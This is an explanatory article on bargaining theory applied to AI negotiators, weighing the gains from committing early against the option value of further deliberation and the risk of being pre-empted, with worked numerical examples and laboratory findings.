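# When an AI negotiator should delay commitment to keep thinking

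## What a negotiator gains and loses by binding itself

Bargaining is the process by which parties try to agree on the terms of a deal that would benefit them both, despite conflicting interests in how to divide the gains. An AI negotiator is a program, today usually built on a language model, that makes and answers offers for a person or organisation, called its principal. Researchers have begun to test such programs. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), for instance, has agents bargain for invented users and checks whether they meet their duties to those users. It concludes that reaching an agreement does not show that the agent represented its user faithfully.

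A negotiator often gains by binding itself to a demand before the other side does. But if it commits before it has thought enough, it may bind itself to the wrong demand, and so can fail its principal. It therefore has to decide when to stop thinking and commit.

### Dividing 100

Suppose a buyer would pay at most 300 for a machine and the seller would accept no less than 200. Any price in between leaves both better off. Their total gain from a deal, called the surplus, is 100, and the price determines how they split it. At 250 each side gains 50, while at 290 the seller gains 90 and the buyer 10. A party's fallback is what it gets without a deal, so it won't accept anything worth less. The seller's fallback is keeping the machine, which is worth 200 to it.

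Bargaining power is a party's ability to secure a larger share of the surplus. Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that a better fallback does not always increase it. If the two sides would have settled at 250 anyway, a rival bid of 240 does not help the seller, who would not give up 250 to take 240. A rival bid of 260 raises the price to 260. The two sides' fallbacks therefore set the lowest and highest prices they could agree on, but can leave a wide range in between.

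A commitment is a step that makes it impossible or damaging for a negotiator to back down later from a stated position. An irrevocable commitment is one the negotiator could not undo, whatever it gave up. Deliberation, or thinking, means computing, gathering information or asking the principal before acting.

### Schelling's argument

Even when two parties know each other's limits, they have no obvious price to settle on. Whatever price they reach, at least one of them would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other knows it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) that tactics determine the outcome when logic does not, and that a party can win by giving up its own freedom to retreat: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled in *Bargaining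 as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes the limit real by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

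A small forfeit may not hold the buyer to his demand. If he would forfeit only $2,000, he would still come out ahead paying $17,500, and a seller who worked this out could hold out for that price. To keep him from paying more than $16,000, the forfeit has to be at least $4,000, the gap between his demand and what the house is worth to him. Muthoo's general rule is that the tactic raises bargaining power only if the negotiator would lose enough by backing down, and that when two sides take incompatible positions, the one that would lose less by backing down is more likely to yield.

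The other side also has to know about the commitment. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing. A party that is known to be out of reach also has an advantage, because no message can arrive in time to deter it from committing.

A commitment must also be credible, and most of the devices humans use to bind themselves can be undone. The seller of the house could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling thought other arrangements were more reliable. A buying agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months has a firmer position than a buyer free to spend what he likes. Union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks may lose their posts if they settle for less than those members expect, and management can see that.

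A negotiator also gains from binding itself only if the other side learns of the commitment before making its own. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each party knows the other's limit, whoever first makes an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if the two bargain by letter, and each promise binds on signing but arrives days later, both may sign before either letter arrives. They have then bound themselves to incompatible prices, and there is no sale.

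A commitment that is visible, credible and early can still harm the party that makes it. Schelling warned of positions that go beyond what the other side can concede. If a buyer binds itself to pay no more than 190 for the machine, wrongly believing that the seller would take 180, it gets no deal and the whole surplus of 100 is lost. The buyer can reduce this risk by first learning more about the seller's limit, but that takes time, which the seller may use to commit.

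### The game of Chicken

Game theorists often use the game of Chicken to show both the gain and the danger of binding oneself. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The payoffs below come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of how AI research could help people and machines cooperate. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

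| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Row drives straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Row can credibly commit to driving straight, Column gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so it swerves. Row then gets 1.5, instead of the 1 it would get if both swerved. Row can't achieve this by talk alone, because Column can pretend not to hear or believe it. But if both drivers commit to driving straight, both get 0, and each would have done better by swerving.

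Whether Row should commit depends on how likely a clash is. Suppose there is a chance q that Column has already committed to driving straight without Row knowing it, and that Column otherwise swerves. Row's average payoff is 1.5 × (1 − q) from committing and 1 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q from swerving, so committing is better only if q is below one half.

That threshold depends on how much each side loses in a clash. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a similar game in which two players each claim or leave an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. Here a player does better to claim unless the rival is more than 99% likely to claim too. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each claims with probability 0.99. They clash about 98% of the time, so each has an expected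 gain of zero even though a clash loses them only 1.

Two negotiators can both commit and still reach a deal, unlike two players in Chicken, because a commitment on price can leave some prices open. A buyer committed to paying no more than 260 and a seller committed to taking no less than 240 can trade at any price from 240 to 260.

### Offers, acceptances and commitments

"Waiting" in a negotiation can mean delaying an offer, acceptance of the other side's offer, or a binding commitment. These are easy to confuse, and advice that suits one may be wrong for another.

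An offer proposes terms. If the seller refuses 220, the buyer can offer 230. An acceptance closes the deal on the other side's terms, so delaying it risks losing an offer already on the table. A commitment limits what the negotiator can offer or accept later. If the seller refuses 220, a buyer committed to that price cannot offer more. A program can therefore trade offers from the first minute, learning about the seller as it goes, and delay only the step that binds it. A buyer may also be committed before it makes any offer, if its principal has publicly staked its reputation on a maximum price.

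Researchers usually model commitment as a separate move. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each agent decides whether to commit before acting. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), Chlaß and Miettinen similarly separated the two steps in a laboratory experiment with people. A proposer suggested how to divide 12 euros, and a responder accepted or refused. Without a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, neither player could commit beforehand. In another, the responder could first commit to a minimum share, and in a third, both players could commit at the same time.

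If the players care only about money, in theory the proposer gets everything in the version without commitment, since the responder gains nothing by refusing. A responder who can commit first should demand 10 and leave the proposer 2. When both can commit simultaneously, the proposer does best by not committing. If the proposer commits to keeping at least 6 and the responder turns out to have committed to 8, there is no deal and the proposer gets 2. Without the commitment, the proposer could have offered 8 and kept 4. If the responder had committed to only 3, an uncommitted proposer could have offered 3 and kept 9. The proposer loses nothing by holding back, because it still makes the next offer.

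People did not play this way. Responders committed to roughly an even split, and proposers committed too, although it could not help them. Yet in the late rounds of both versions with commitment, almost no money was wasted, while deals kept failing in the version without it. Chlaß and Miettinen find the pattern consistent with reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. A program that maximises its principal's payoff may have neither motive, so it isn't safe to assume that software would produce the same result.

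### Thinking and binding in software

An AI negotiator can deliberate in several ways, some much slower than others. It can compute, for example by comparing more possible demands or working through more of the other side's likely replies. It can search for comparable prices or the terms of past deals. It can also ask its principal, which may take hours but can settle questions that computing can't, such as how badly the principal needs the machine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations require the principal's explicit approval before an agent makes irreversible or high-value commitments. Such a rule requires the slowest form of deliberation for the very decisions where a rival might commit first.

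Software may differ from people most in how it can bind itself. Schelling thought it remarkable that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and he considered most of the available methods ambiguous or unsure. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* separates "soft" devices, which penalize backing down, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. Public pledges and staked reputations are soft. An AI agent can use human devices, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives escrow payments and legal contracts as examples. The agent can also use smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, and tamper-resistant hardware.

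*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an especially strict arrangement. The agent must attach to every action a proof that the action complies with the contract. A gate between the agent and its tools runs a small checker on the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In one example, the agent books hotels under a spending limit of 2,000. It cannot book a room at 2,100 even if it later concludes that the room would be worth the money, whereas a human buyer who had only sworn to stop at 2,000 could still book it.

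Software can also make its commitments easier to verify. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews work, going back to 2004, on programs that read each other's code and choose their actions accordingly. People can't inspect each other's intentions this way. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that the other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, or someone may change it after the inspection. A language model that writes "this is my final offer" isn't committed to that offer unless something outside the conversation enforces it.

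Binding commitments also carry risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability of AI systems to make commitments can enable extortion and can prevent recourse when the stakes are high. Even an honest negotiator has reason to be careful. A person who has pledged too much can look for an excuse to concede, perhaps by reinterpreting the pledge. An AI negotiator bound by a checker that tests each payment against a fixed limit can't do that, so a mistake it makes before binding itself is harder to repair afterwards.

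### What the decision turns on

In the machine example, suppose the buyer does not know whether the seller's limit is 200 or 240, and the two are equally likely. For simplicity, assume each side will accept terms that are only as good as its fallback. The choice between committing now and thinking longer depends on three quantities.

The gain from committing first is how much more the buyer gets by binding itself before the seller does. If nobody commits and the two sides split the surplus evenly, the buyer gets 50 or 30, an average of 40. If the buyer commits to 240 at once, the seller agrees whichever limit is the true one and the buyer gets 60, so the gain from committing first is 20.

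If the buyer discovered the seller's limit before choosing its demand, it would commit to 200 or 240, depending on the limit, and gain 100 or 60, an average of 80. The gain from knowing more is 20, the difference between this average and what the buyer would expect from committing without knowing the limit.

But waiting carries pre-emption risk, the chance that the seller commits first while the buyer is still gathering information. If the seller commits to 300, the buyer gets nothing instead of the 60 it could have secured at the start.

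## Working out whether committing first would pay

In the machine example, the buyer gained 20 by committing to 240 at once. This assumed that the seller was still free to agree and that the buyer's commitment would hold. Economists have built several models of what happens when both sides try to commit, and the models differ on how often this ends without a deal. The outcome depends heavily on what each side knows about the penalty for backing down, and on whether it can choose to accept that penalty.

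The examples below use the same machine but assume that both sides know the limits of 200 and 300, which leaves a surplus of 100 to divide. A demand of 70 means a claim to 70 of that surplus, so the price is 230 if the buyer makes the demand and 270 if the seller does.

### When the cost of backing down is unknown

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) turned Schelling's argument, which he had made through examples, into a formal game. Both sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, they have a deal. If not, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then chooses whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer. If both stand firm, they get nothing.

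*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the game with simple numbers. Backing down costs a side either nothing or more than the whole surplus, so a side that draws the high cost never backs down. Each side independently draws the high cost with probability q. If both sides back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left.

Suppose q is 0.4 and both sides were going to ask for 50. The seller considers asking for 75 instead. Each side will then back down if it can do so without penalty, which gives four possible outcomes.

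| Who has a high cost of backing down | Chance | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Only the seller | 24% | 75 | 25 |
| Only the buyer | 24% | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 16% | 0 | 0 |

Asking for 75 gets the seller 52.5 on average, which is better than settling for 50, even with a 16% chance of losing everything. The buyer can reason the same way, so the even split does not last. Dutta proves that whenever q is below one half, every equilibrium of this game carries some risk of impasse.

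In one such equilibrium, each side demands (1 + q)/2 of the surplus, which is 70 here. They reach an impasse 16% of the time, and each expects 42. Both would prefer a certain 50, but neither can get it alone. A side that gives way at the start receives only the 30 the other has left it, so it does better to gamble. These impasses happen even though neither side has miscalculated or misjudged the size of the surplus.

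Such an equilibrium exists even when commitments nearly always hold. At q = 0.9, each side demands 95 and the talks fail 81% of the time. Each side still expects 9.5, more than the 5 that the other's demand would leave it. The even split is also an equilibrium at this q, because a side that asked for more than 50 would lose the deal at least 81% of the time. Which equilibrium the negotiators reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

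Dutta then changes one assumption so that both sides can see the costs of backing down soon after making their demands, as they can in many disputes. His example is the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who clashed with the government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody could be sure in advance which way public opinion would go. Hazare then drew so much support that retreating would have ruined his credibility. The government had less to lose, and it backed down.

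If the costs become almost fully known in this way, and can take any value from zero to more than the whole surplus, impasse often disappears. It never occurs when the two sides face the same cost, or when their costs are independent and high values are likely enough. A larger demand now makes the other side less likely to back down, because it leaves them less to accept. Each side would therefore prefer to have the smaller demand if the two are going to conflict.

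### When both sides know the cost

An AI negotiator can make its cost of backing down public from the start, for instance by placing a deposit that it forfeits in proportion to how far it retreats. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, studied such partial commitments. Each side states the share it wants and can later back down at a cost. Under certain assumptions, the game has a single equilibrium, in which a side's share grows with the cost to it of each further step back.

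Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, works out a simple version. Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing 100, and each unit that either side retreats from its demand costs that side 1. The seller demands 95, leaving the buyer 5. If the buyer demands 20, the two demands exceed the total by 15. If the buyer then backed down, it would receive 5 and pay 15, so it would rather have no deal. If the seller backed down, it would receive 80 and pay 15, leaving it 65. The seller therefore gives way and the buyer gets 20, because the seller's high demand left the buyer too little to make retreat worthwhile.

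A seller who asks for 60 is safe from this. The buyer would have to demand more than 80 to make backing down worse for itself than no deal. The seller would then prefer no deal too, so the buyer does better to take 40.

Let k₁ be what the first side loses for each unit it retreats, and k₂ the same for the second side. The first side's share in equilibrium lies between k₁/(1 + k₁ + k₂) and (1 + k₁)/(1 + k₁ + k₂). If k₁ and k₂ are both 1, each side can get anything from a third to two thirds of the surplus. If the first side raises k₁ to 4 and k₂ stays at 1, its share is between two thirds and five sixths. No surplus is wasted in these equilibria, because each side can work out who would give way and demands accordingly.

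Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023) extends the game to many rounds. If neither side gives way, both make new demands in the next round and are no longer bound by their old ones. A less aggressive demand still weakens the other side's ability to commit, because it gives that side room to back down. Patience now helps too. Suppose both sides face the same extremely large penalty for backing down, and they never settle on one outcome when another would be better for both. If each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 5% for the first side and 10% for the second, the first side gets two thirds.

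The model also assumes that negotiators are penalized only for retreating openly, and Dutta gives an example. When Canada and the United States negotiated over Arctic waters between 1985 and 1988, Canada's public claim to sovereignty left it little room for compromise. In a later round the Canadians avoided the question of sovereignty, so they could back down without the public treating it as a defeat. A deposit held by a program would still have penalized them if its terms measured retreat by outcome. The designer of such a deposit has to decide what counts as backing down, which affects how firmly the deposit binds.

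### When a commitment may fail to bind

With some commitments, the negotiator can't choose to back down and is freed only if the commitment device fails. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, illustrate such a failure with climate talks. A country commits to a position based on its emissions per head, and then new evidence shows that those emissions are much higher than anyone thought. The position is no longer justified, so the country's negotiators are free to abandon it.

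In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen analysed bargaining with devices like this. In a simple version that shows their main result, the surplus is 1, so every number is a share of it. Each side either attempts to claim all of it or waits, without seeing what the other does. An attempt binds with probability q, independently of whether the other side's does.

- If neither side ends up bound, they split the surplus evenly.
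- If exactly one is bound, it takes everything. (In practice it would leave the other side a little, so that the other has a reason to agree.)
- If both are bound, there is no deal.

If both sides attempt to commit, each has a probability q(1 − q) of being bound while its rival is not, in which case it gets 1. With probability (1 − q)² both attempts fail and it gets one half. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − q²)/2. If it waits while its rival attempts, it gets one half when the rival's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)/2. The table also gives its payoffs against a rival that waits.

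| | Rival waits | Rival attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | (1 + q)/2 | (1 − q²)/2 |
| Wait | 1/2 | (1 − q)/2 |

For any q strictly between 0 and 1, attempting is better than waiting, by q/2 if the rival waits and by the smaller amount q(1 − q)/2 if the rival attempts. If making an attempt takes less than q(1 − q)/2 off a side's payoff, both sides attempt, and they end in conflict with probability q². At q = 0.8, the talks fail 64% of the time and each side's expected payoff is 0.18, compared with 0.5 if both had waited. But a side that waited while its rival attempted would expect only 0.10.

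*Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022), a review of this branch of the theory, has a similar key finding: costly commitments that may fail can make waste unavoidable. Dutta's 2011 paper explains why its results are milder. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a side is equally likely to be bound whatever it demands, so it gains nothing by moderating its demand. When a side can choose whether to back down, a moderate demand makes the other side more willing to concede. Someone assessing a real commitment device can therefore ask whether the agent could pay to escape it. A forfeitable deposit resembles the models of Muthoo and Dutta, while a program that blocks every payment above a limit is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's.

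#### Certain commitments

At q = 1, waiting becomes the better reply to a rival that attempts commitment. The rival's attempt is sure to bind, so a second attempt can only produce conflict. Both choices yield nothing, but attempting also has a cost. Against a rival that waits, attempting still yields 1 instead of one half. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) analyses this case, where commitments are irrevocable and cost a little. In equilibria where neither side randomises, one party takes the whole surplus. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, disagreement is very likely.

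In the simple version, suppose an attempt to commit lowers a side's payoff by c. Both sides are indifferent between attempting and waiting only if each attempts with probability 1 − 2c. When c is 0.01, each attempts 98% of the time, so both attempt about 96% of the time and each expects a payoff of 0.01.

This matters for software because software may be able to make commitments that almost never fail. People often leave themselves a way out, and against a rival whose commitments fail one time in five, it makes sense to attempt a commitment even after seeing the rival attempt one. Doing so gives an expected share of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for staying flexible. An AI negotiator that learned this habit from human bargaining would do badly against a program whose commitments always hold, because it would get no deal instead of a poor one and still bear the expense of committing.

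Reliable commitments do not prevent conflict by themselves. At q = 0.99, attempting to commit when the other side does too is worth only about 0.005, so a cost of 1% of the surplus is enough to deter it. But if commitments are free, both sides still attempt and the talks fail 98% of the time. And if q is exactly 1 but the two sides move without seeing each other, they return to the equilibrium where conflict is nearly certain. The reversal helps a negotiator that can check whether its rival has already committed, or that has some other reason to know which of them will. Builders may therefore gain as much from giving a negotiator a way to check this as from giving it a way to commit.

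### Who makes the next offer, and how many must agree

A negotiator that knows it will make the next offer has less reason to commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) analyses talks in which two sides take turns to propose. Before each offer, both can commit to a minimum share at a small cost, and the commitments lapse at the end of the round. As in the 12-euro experiment, the proposer should not commit, since it can match whatever the responder has committed to. The responder, knowing this, commits to the largest share the proposer would concede rather than wait another round.

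The result is that the two sides agree immediately, and the side that responds first has an advantage. Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value to both sides each round. Without commitment, and with no limit on the number of rounds, the first proposer gets about 52.6 of 100 and the responder 47.4. As the cost of committing approaches zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the proposer's share approaches 47.4 and the responder's 52.6.

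The outcome depends on the commitments being short. If a demand carries over into later rounds, the side facing it cannot rely on the next round starting without it, and surplus is lost. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments decay at random, and a side whose commitment has decayed can commit again. Bargaining then becomes a war of attrition, in which holding out hurts both sides and the first to concede gets the smaller share. An instruction that expires at the end of each session, such as a price limit that the principal resets every morning, is less dangerous in this respect than one that lasts until someone cancels it.

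The number of parties that must agree also matters. Miettinen and Vanberg studied three or more parties dividing a surplus. In each round, every party can declare that it will reject any share below some minimum, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability. One party, chosen at random, then proposes a division, and the others vote.

If every party must agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. There is also an efficient equilibrium, but only if the parties are few and their declarations are likely enough to bind. The delay gets worse as the number of parties rises. If the voting rule requires anything less than unanimity, even all parties but one, there is no such delay in any equilibrium where the parties follow the same strategy each round.

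The reason is that partners compete for a place in the winning group. Suppose three partners are dividing 90 and two votes are enough. If one partner refuses to accept less than 50, the proposer can offer the other partner a smaller share and win with that vote instead. Under unanimity the proposer needs every vote, and each partner can gamble that its own declaration will hold while the others' fail. The model leaves out any harm the majority may do to a party it outvotes, and it assumes that an immediate deal is best for the group.

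A sale between one buyer and one seller resembles a decision that requires unanimity, because both must agree, but this changes once either side can deal with someone else. A buyer's agent that commits to paying no more than 210 may get that price from a seller with no other customer. If a second buyer is ready to pay 230, the commitment mainly prevents the first buyer from competing.

### What people did in the laboratory

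In all these models, negotiators care only about their own payoff and reason well. Chlaß and Miettinen used their 12-euro experiment to test how far people behave that way. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and assigned 96 to each of three versions: no commitment, commitment by the responder only, and commitment by both. Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new opponent in each. Commitments were absolute because the computer blocked any division that broke one.

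No responder committed to the 10 euros that is optimal in theory, and the average commitment was about 6.4. Proposers in the version without commitment had almost the same strategic advantage, and they used it more freely. Seven of them tried to keep 10 euros or more, a total of 39 times, and proposers demanded more as the session went on.

Responders still earned more with commitment. By the end of the session they were earning about 6 euros a round in either version with it, compared with about 3.6 without it. Theory predicted a rise from 0 to 10, so they got roughly a quarter of the predicted gain. Proposers' late-round payoffs in the two versions with commitment did not differ significantly from those without it, although proposers earned about 0.4 euros more when both sides could commit than when only the responder could. The responders' extra money therefore came mainly from deals that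 would otherwise have failed. Agreement in the late rounds was 21 percentage points more likely when the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. Proposers could see the responder's minimum, so they did not have to guess what the responder would accept.

Players departed furthest from theory in the version where both could commit. In theory, proposers should have held back, but by the last rounds nearly everyone in both roles was committing to 5 or 6 euros. This did little damage because the two sides had come to expect the same split. An aversion to unequal outcomes cannot explain the whole pattern, since it should also have restrained proposers in the version without commitment. A model in which players make random errors cannot explain it either, because it predicts that responders would commit to more than proposers.

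Simultaneous commitments are riskier when two negotiators don't share an idea of what is fair. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs had to agree how to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. The tickets gave one person a chance of a large prize, typically $20, and the other a chance of a small one, typically $5. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, although everyone knew how many tickets there were to divide. Pairs failed most often when they knew enough to apply more than one principle, such as equal tickets or equal expected winnings, or when they were unsure what the other knew. Two programs from different developers could disagree in the same way, each committing to a split that looks reasonable by its own standard.

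Chlaß and Miettinen also discuss two earlier experiments that bear on AI negotiators. In 2001, Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy let people bargain through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. The side that sent the delegate gained, whether it was proposing or responding. An AI agent with a published mandate is much the same kind of delegate. In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, responders chose a minimum share and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the minimum credible. But responders committed to much the same amounts whether or not they knew the proposer's commitment, so they ignored the information that matters most when commitments are firm.

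### Conditions under which committing first pays

The models and experiments suggest several checks that someone building or judging an AI negotiator can apply to a particular negotiation. A failed check does not always rule out committing, but it usually means the AI should make a smaller demand or a weaker commitment.

- **The other side is still free.** If it has already made a commitment that is sure to hold, an incompatible one adds only cost. If its commitments often fail, a second one may still be worth attempting.
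- **It will see the commitment before making its own.** Two sides that commit unseen can collide most of the time, even when both understand the danger.
- **The commitment costs less than it is likely to gain.** In the all-or-nothing model the limit is q/2 of the surplus against a side that waits and q(1 − q)/2 against one that attempts.
- **The demand leaves the other side room to retreat.** What the other side would receive has to exceed what it would pay to back down, including any penalty it has arranged for itself.
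- **The negotiator will not be making the next offer.** If it will, it can usually do better by staying flexible and matching whatever the other side commits to.
- **The other side has nobody else to deal with.** A rival bidder, or a voting rule that allows a deal without the negotiator, turns a firm demand into a reason to exclude it.
- **The other side would accept a small share over nothing.** Many people would not, and with them a commitment near an even split is safer than the one that theory recommends.
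- **The negotiator knows enough to choose its demand.** All these calculations took the surplus of 100 as known, which a buyer unsure of the seller's limit cannot do.

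## Weighing more thinking against the risk of being pre-empted

Whether a buyer who is unsure of the seller's limit should commit now or find out more first depends on five quantities:

- V_now is what the buyer expects to get by committing at once.
- V_inf is what it expects if it thinks first and then commits.
- V_second is what it gets if the seller commits first.
- h is the pre-emption risk.
- k is the cost of the delay itself, which the buyer bears whether or not the seller moves.

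A buyer who waits gets V_inf with probability 1 − h and V_second with probability h, and loses k either way. Waiting is therefore better if

(1 − h) × V_inf + h × V_second − k > V_now.

As long as being pre-empted is worse than committing after thinking, this rearranges to

h < (V_inf − V_now − k) / (V_inf − V_second).

The top of the fraction is the net gain from thinking if the seller stays idle. The bottom is how much worse off the buyer is if the seller moves during the wait.

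### A worked example

In the machine example, the seller's limit is 200 and the buyer's is 300, so the surplus is 100. This time the seller has a bid from another customer. The buyer thinks the bid is equally likely to be 210 or 240, which makes the seller's fallback worth either 10 or 40 of the 100.

If the buyer commits to a price of 240, it demands 60 of the surplus and the seller agrees in both cases. If it commits to 210, it demands 90, but the seller agrees only half the time, so the demand is worth 45 on average. The first commitment is better, so V_now is 60. A buyer who knew the bid would demand 90 when the seller would agree to it and 60 otherwise, so V_inf is 75. Suppose a seller who moved first would commit to 280, leaving the buyer 20.

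If delay costs nothing, the buyer should wait when h is below 15/55, or 27%. If delay costs 4, the limit falls to 11/55, or 20%.

The risk usually grows the longer the buyer pauses. If the seller has a 10% chance of committing in any given hour, the total risk is 19% after two hours and 27.1% after three. A three-hour inquiry is just worth making if it is free. If each hour costs 2, a two-hour inquiry is still barely worthwhile, but the highest acceptable risk for a three-hour inquiry drops to 16%, so the buyer should commit at once instead.

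The next table changes one part of the example at a time, with no cost of delay.

| Change | V_now | V_inf | V_second | Wait if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 | 20 | 27% |
| A seller who commits first leaves the buyer nothing | 60 | 75 | 0 | 20% |
| A seller who commits first leaves the buyer 40 | 60 | 75 | 40 | 43% |
| The other bid is 220 or 230 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 9% |
| The other bid is 200 or 250 | 50 | 75 | 20 | 45% |
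| The lower bid has a two-thirds chance | 60 | 80 | 20 | 33% |
| The lower bid has a 90% chance | 81 | 87 | 20 | 9% |
| The inquiry gives the right answer only 80% of the time | 60 | 66 | 20 | 13% |

Waiting is more attractive when the two possible bids are further apart, because an uninformed buyer then has to concede more to be sure of a deal, while an informed buyer's average payoff stays at 75. Information helps most when the chance of the lower bid is two-thirds, since demanding 60 and demanding 90 are then worth the same. It would seldom change the demand of a buyer who is already 90% sure.

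An inquiry is worth nothing if it can't change the buyer's demand. If its answer is right less than two thirds of the time, the buyer should demand 60 even when the answer favors the lower bid, so it might as well have committed at the start.

### Option value

Economists worked out the first half of this rule, the gain from keeping a choice open, for decisions unrelated to bargaining. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the development of natural land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates that model with two periods. Development can't be undone, so only preserving the land in the first period leaves both choices open in the second, when the future benefits of development become clear. The extra value of keeping the choice open is its option value, which the OECD describes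 as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Fisher shows that this has the same form as the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. Both equal the average of the best results minus the best average result. For the buyer, that is 75 − 60, or 15. Option value cannot be negative when nobody else acts during the wait, because a decision-maker can always ignore what it learns.

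In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a factory that costs 800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 now. Next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an average profit of 300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 386, so a firm that builds now gives up 86 even though the project is profitable. If the factory cost less than 642, the firm should build at once, because the year's lost revenue would outweigh the value of what it could learn by waiting.

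These effects can be large. In simulations from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), an investor facing ordinary conditions may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Pindyck adds that a firm may have no time to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. If the competitor's entry would leave the firm with nothing, then under the waiting rule the firm should delay only when the risk of entry within the year is below 86/386, or about 22%.

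### When a rival can move first

Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, weighed option value against the advantage of moving first. In their model, a firm can fix its capacity early, which leads its rival to produce less, or wait and adjust to demand. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, reports their finding that the firm does better to commit early when uncertainty is modest, but to stay flexible when demand is volatile enough.

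That conclusion assumes that a firm must either commit early or wait, and that if it commits early it cannot add capacity later. In Giovanni Maggi's model, the firm can commit in part and expand later. In Ruble's version of Maggi's model, the future cost of capacity is uncertain. The firm always gains by buying some capacity early, unless costs might rise so far that nobody would produce. It first buys at least as much as it would want in the worst case, then adds more if costs turn out low.

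A buyer can sometimes do the same. Suppose it can set a spending limit of 240 that the seller can see and that the buyer can later lower but never raise. The seller then gains nothing by committing to 280, so a pre-empted buyer is left with at least 60 instead of 20. With V_second at 60 and no cost of delay, waiting is at least as good as closing the deal now, whatever the risk of pre-emption. Even with a delay cost of 4, the buyer should wait unless that risk exceeds 73%. This works only if 240 is enough to satisfy the seller in the worst case.

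In the table above, h was also fixed. But when both sides are deciding whether to wait, each side's haste raises the other's risk of being pre-empted. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, study two firms that can each make an irreversible investment whose income fluctuates. A firm without a rival waits until the income is well above the break-even level. With a rival, neither firm can wait for the ideal moment, because the other would invest just beforehand. The first firm therefore invests as soon as investing first is worth as much as investing second.

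Mason and Weeds's formulas imply that, with the values from one of their illustrations and a volatility of 20% a year, a lone firm waits until income is 86% above break-even, while a firm facing a rival waits only until income is 14% above. As uncertainty grows, the lone firm's threshold rises without limit, but the threshold for a firm facing a rival has a ceiling if the first mover keeps a lasting advantage.

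More uncertainty can even make the leader invest sooner, but only when the leader benefits from the follower's entry. The effect was slight for all the values that Mason and Weeds tried. A negotiator seldom benefits when the other side commits, so the ceiling is the more useful result. The threat of pre-emption can remove most of the value of waiting, however much there is to learn.

Both firms may still delay if they would do nearly as well by investing together, as when two manufacturers need a common standard. Mason and Weeds contrast this with a patent race, where the winner excludes the loser. Even when joint delay is an equilibrium, there is always another equilibrium in which one firm invests first.

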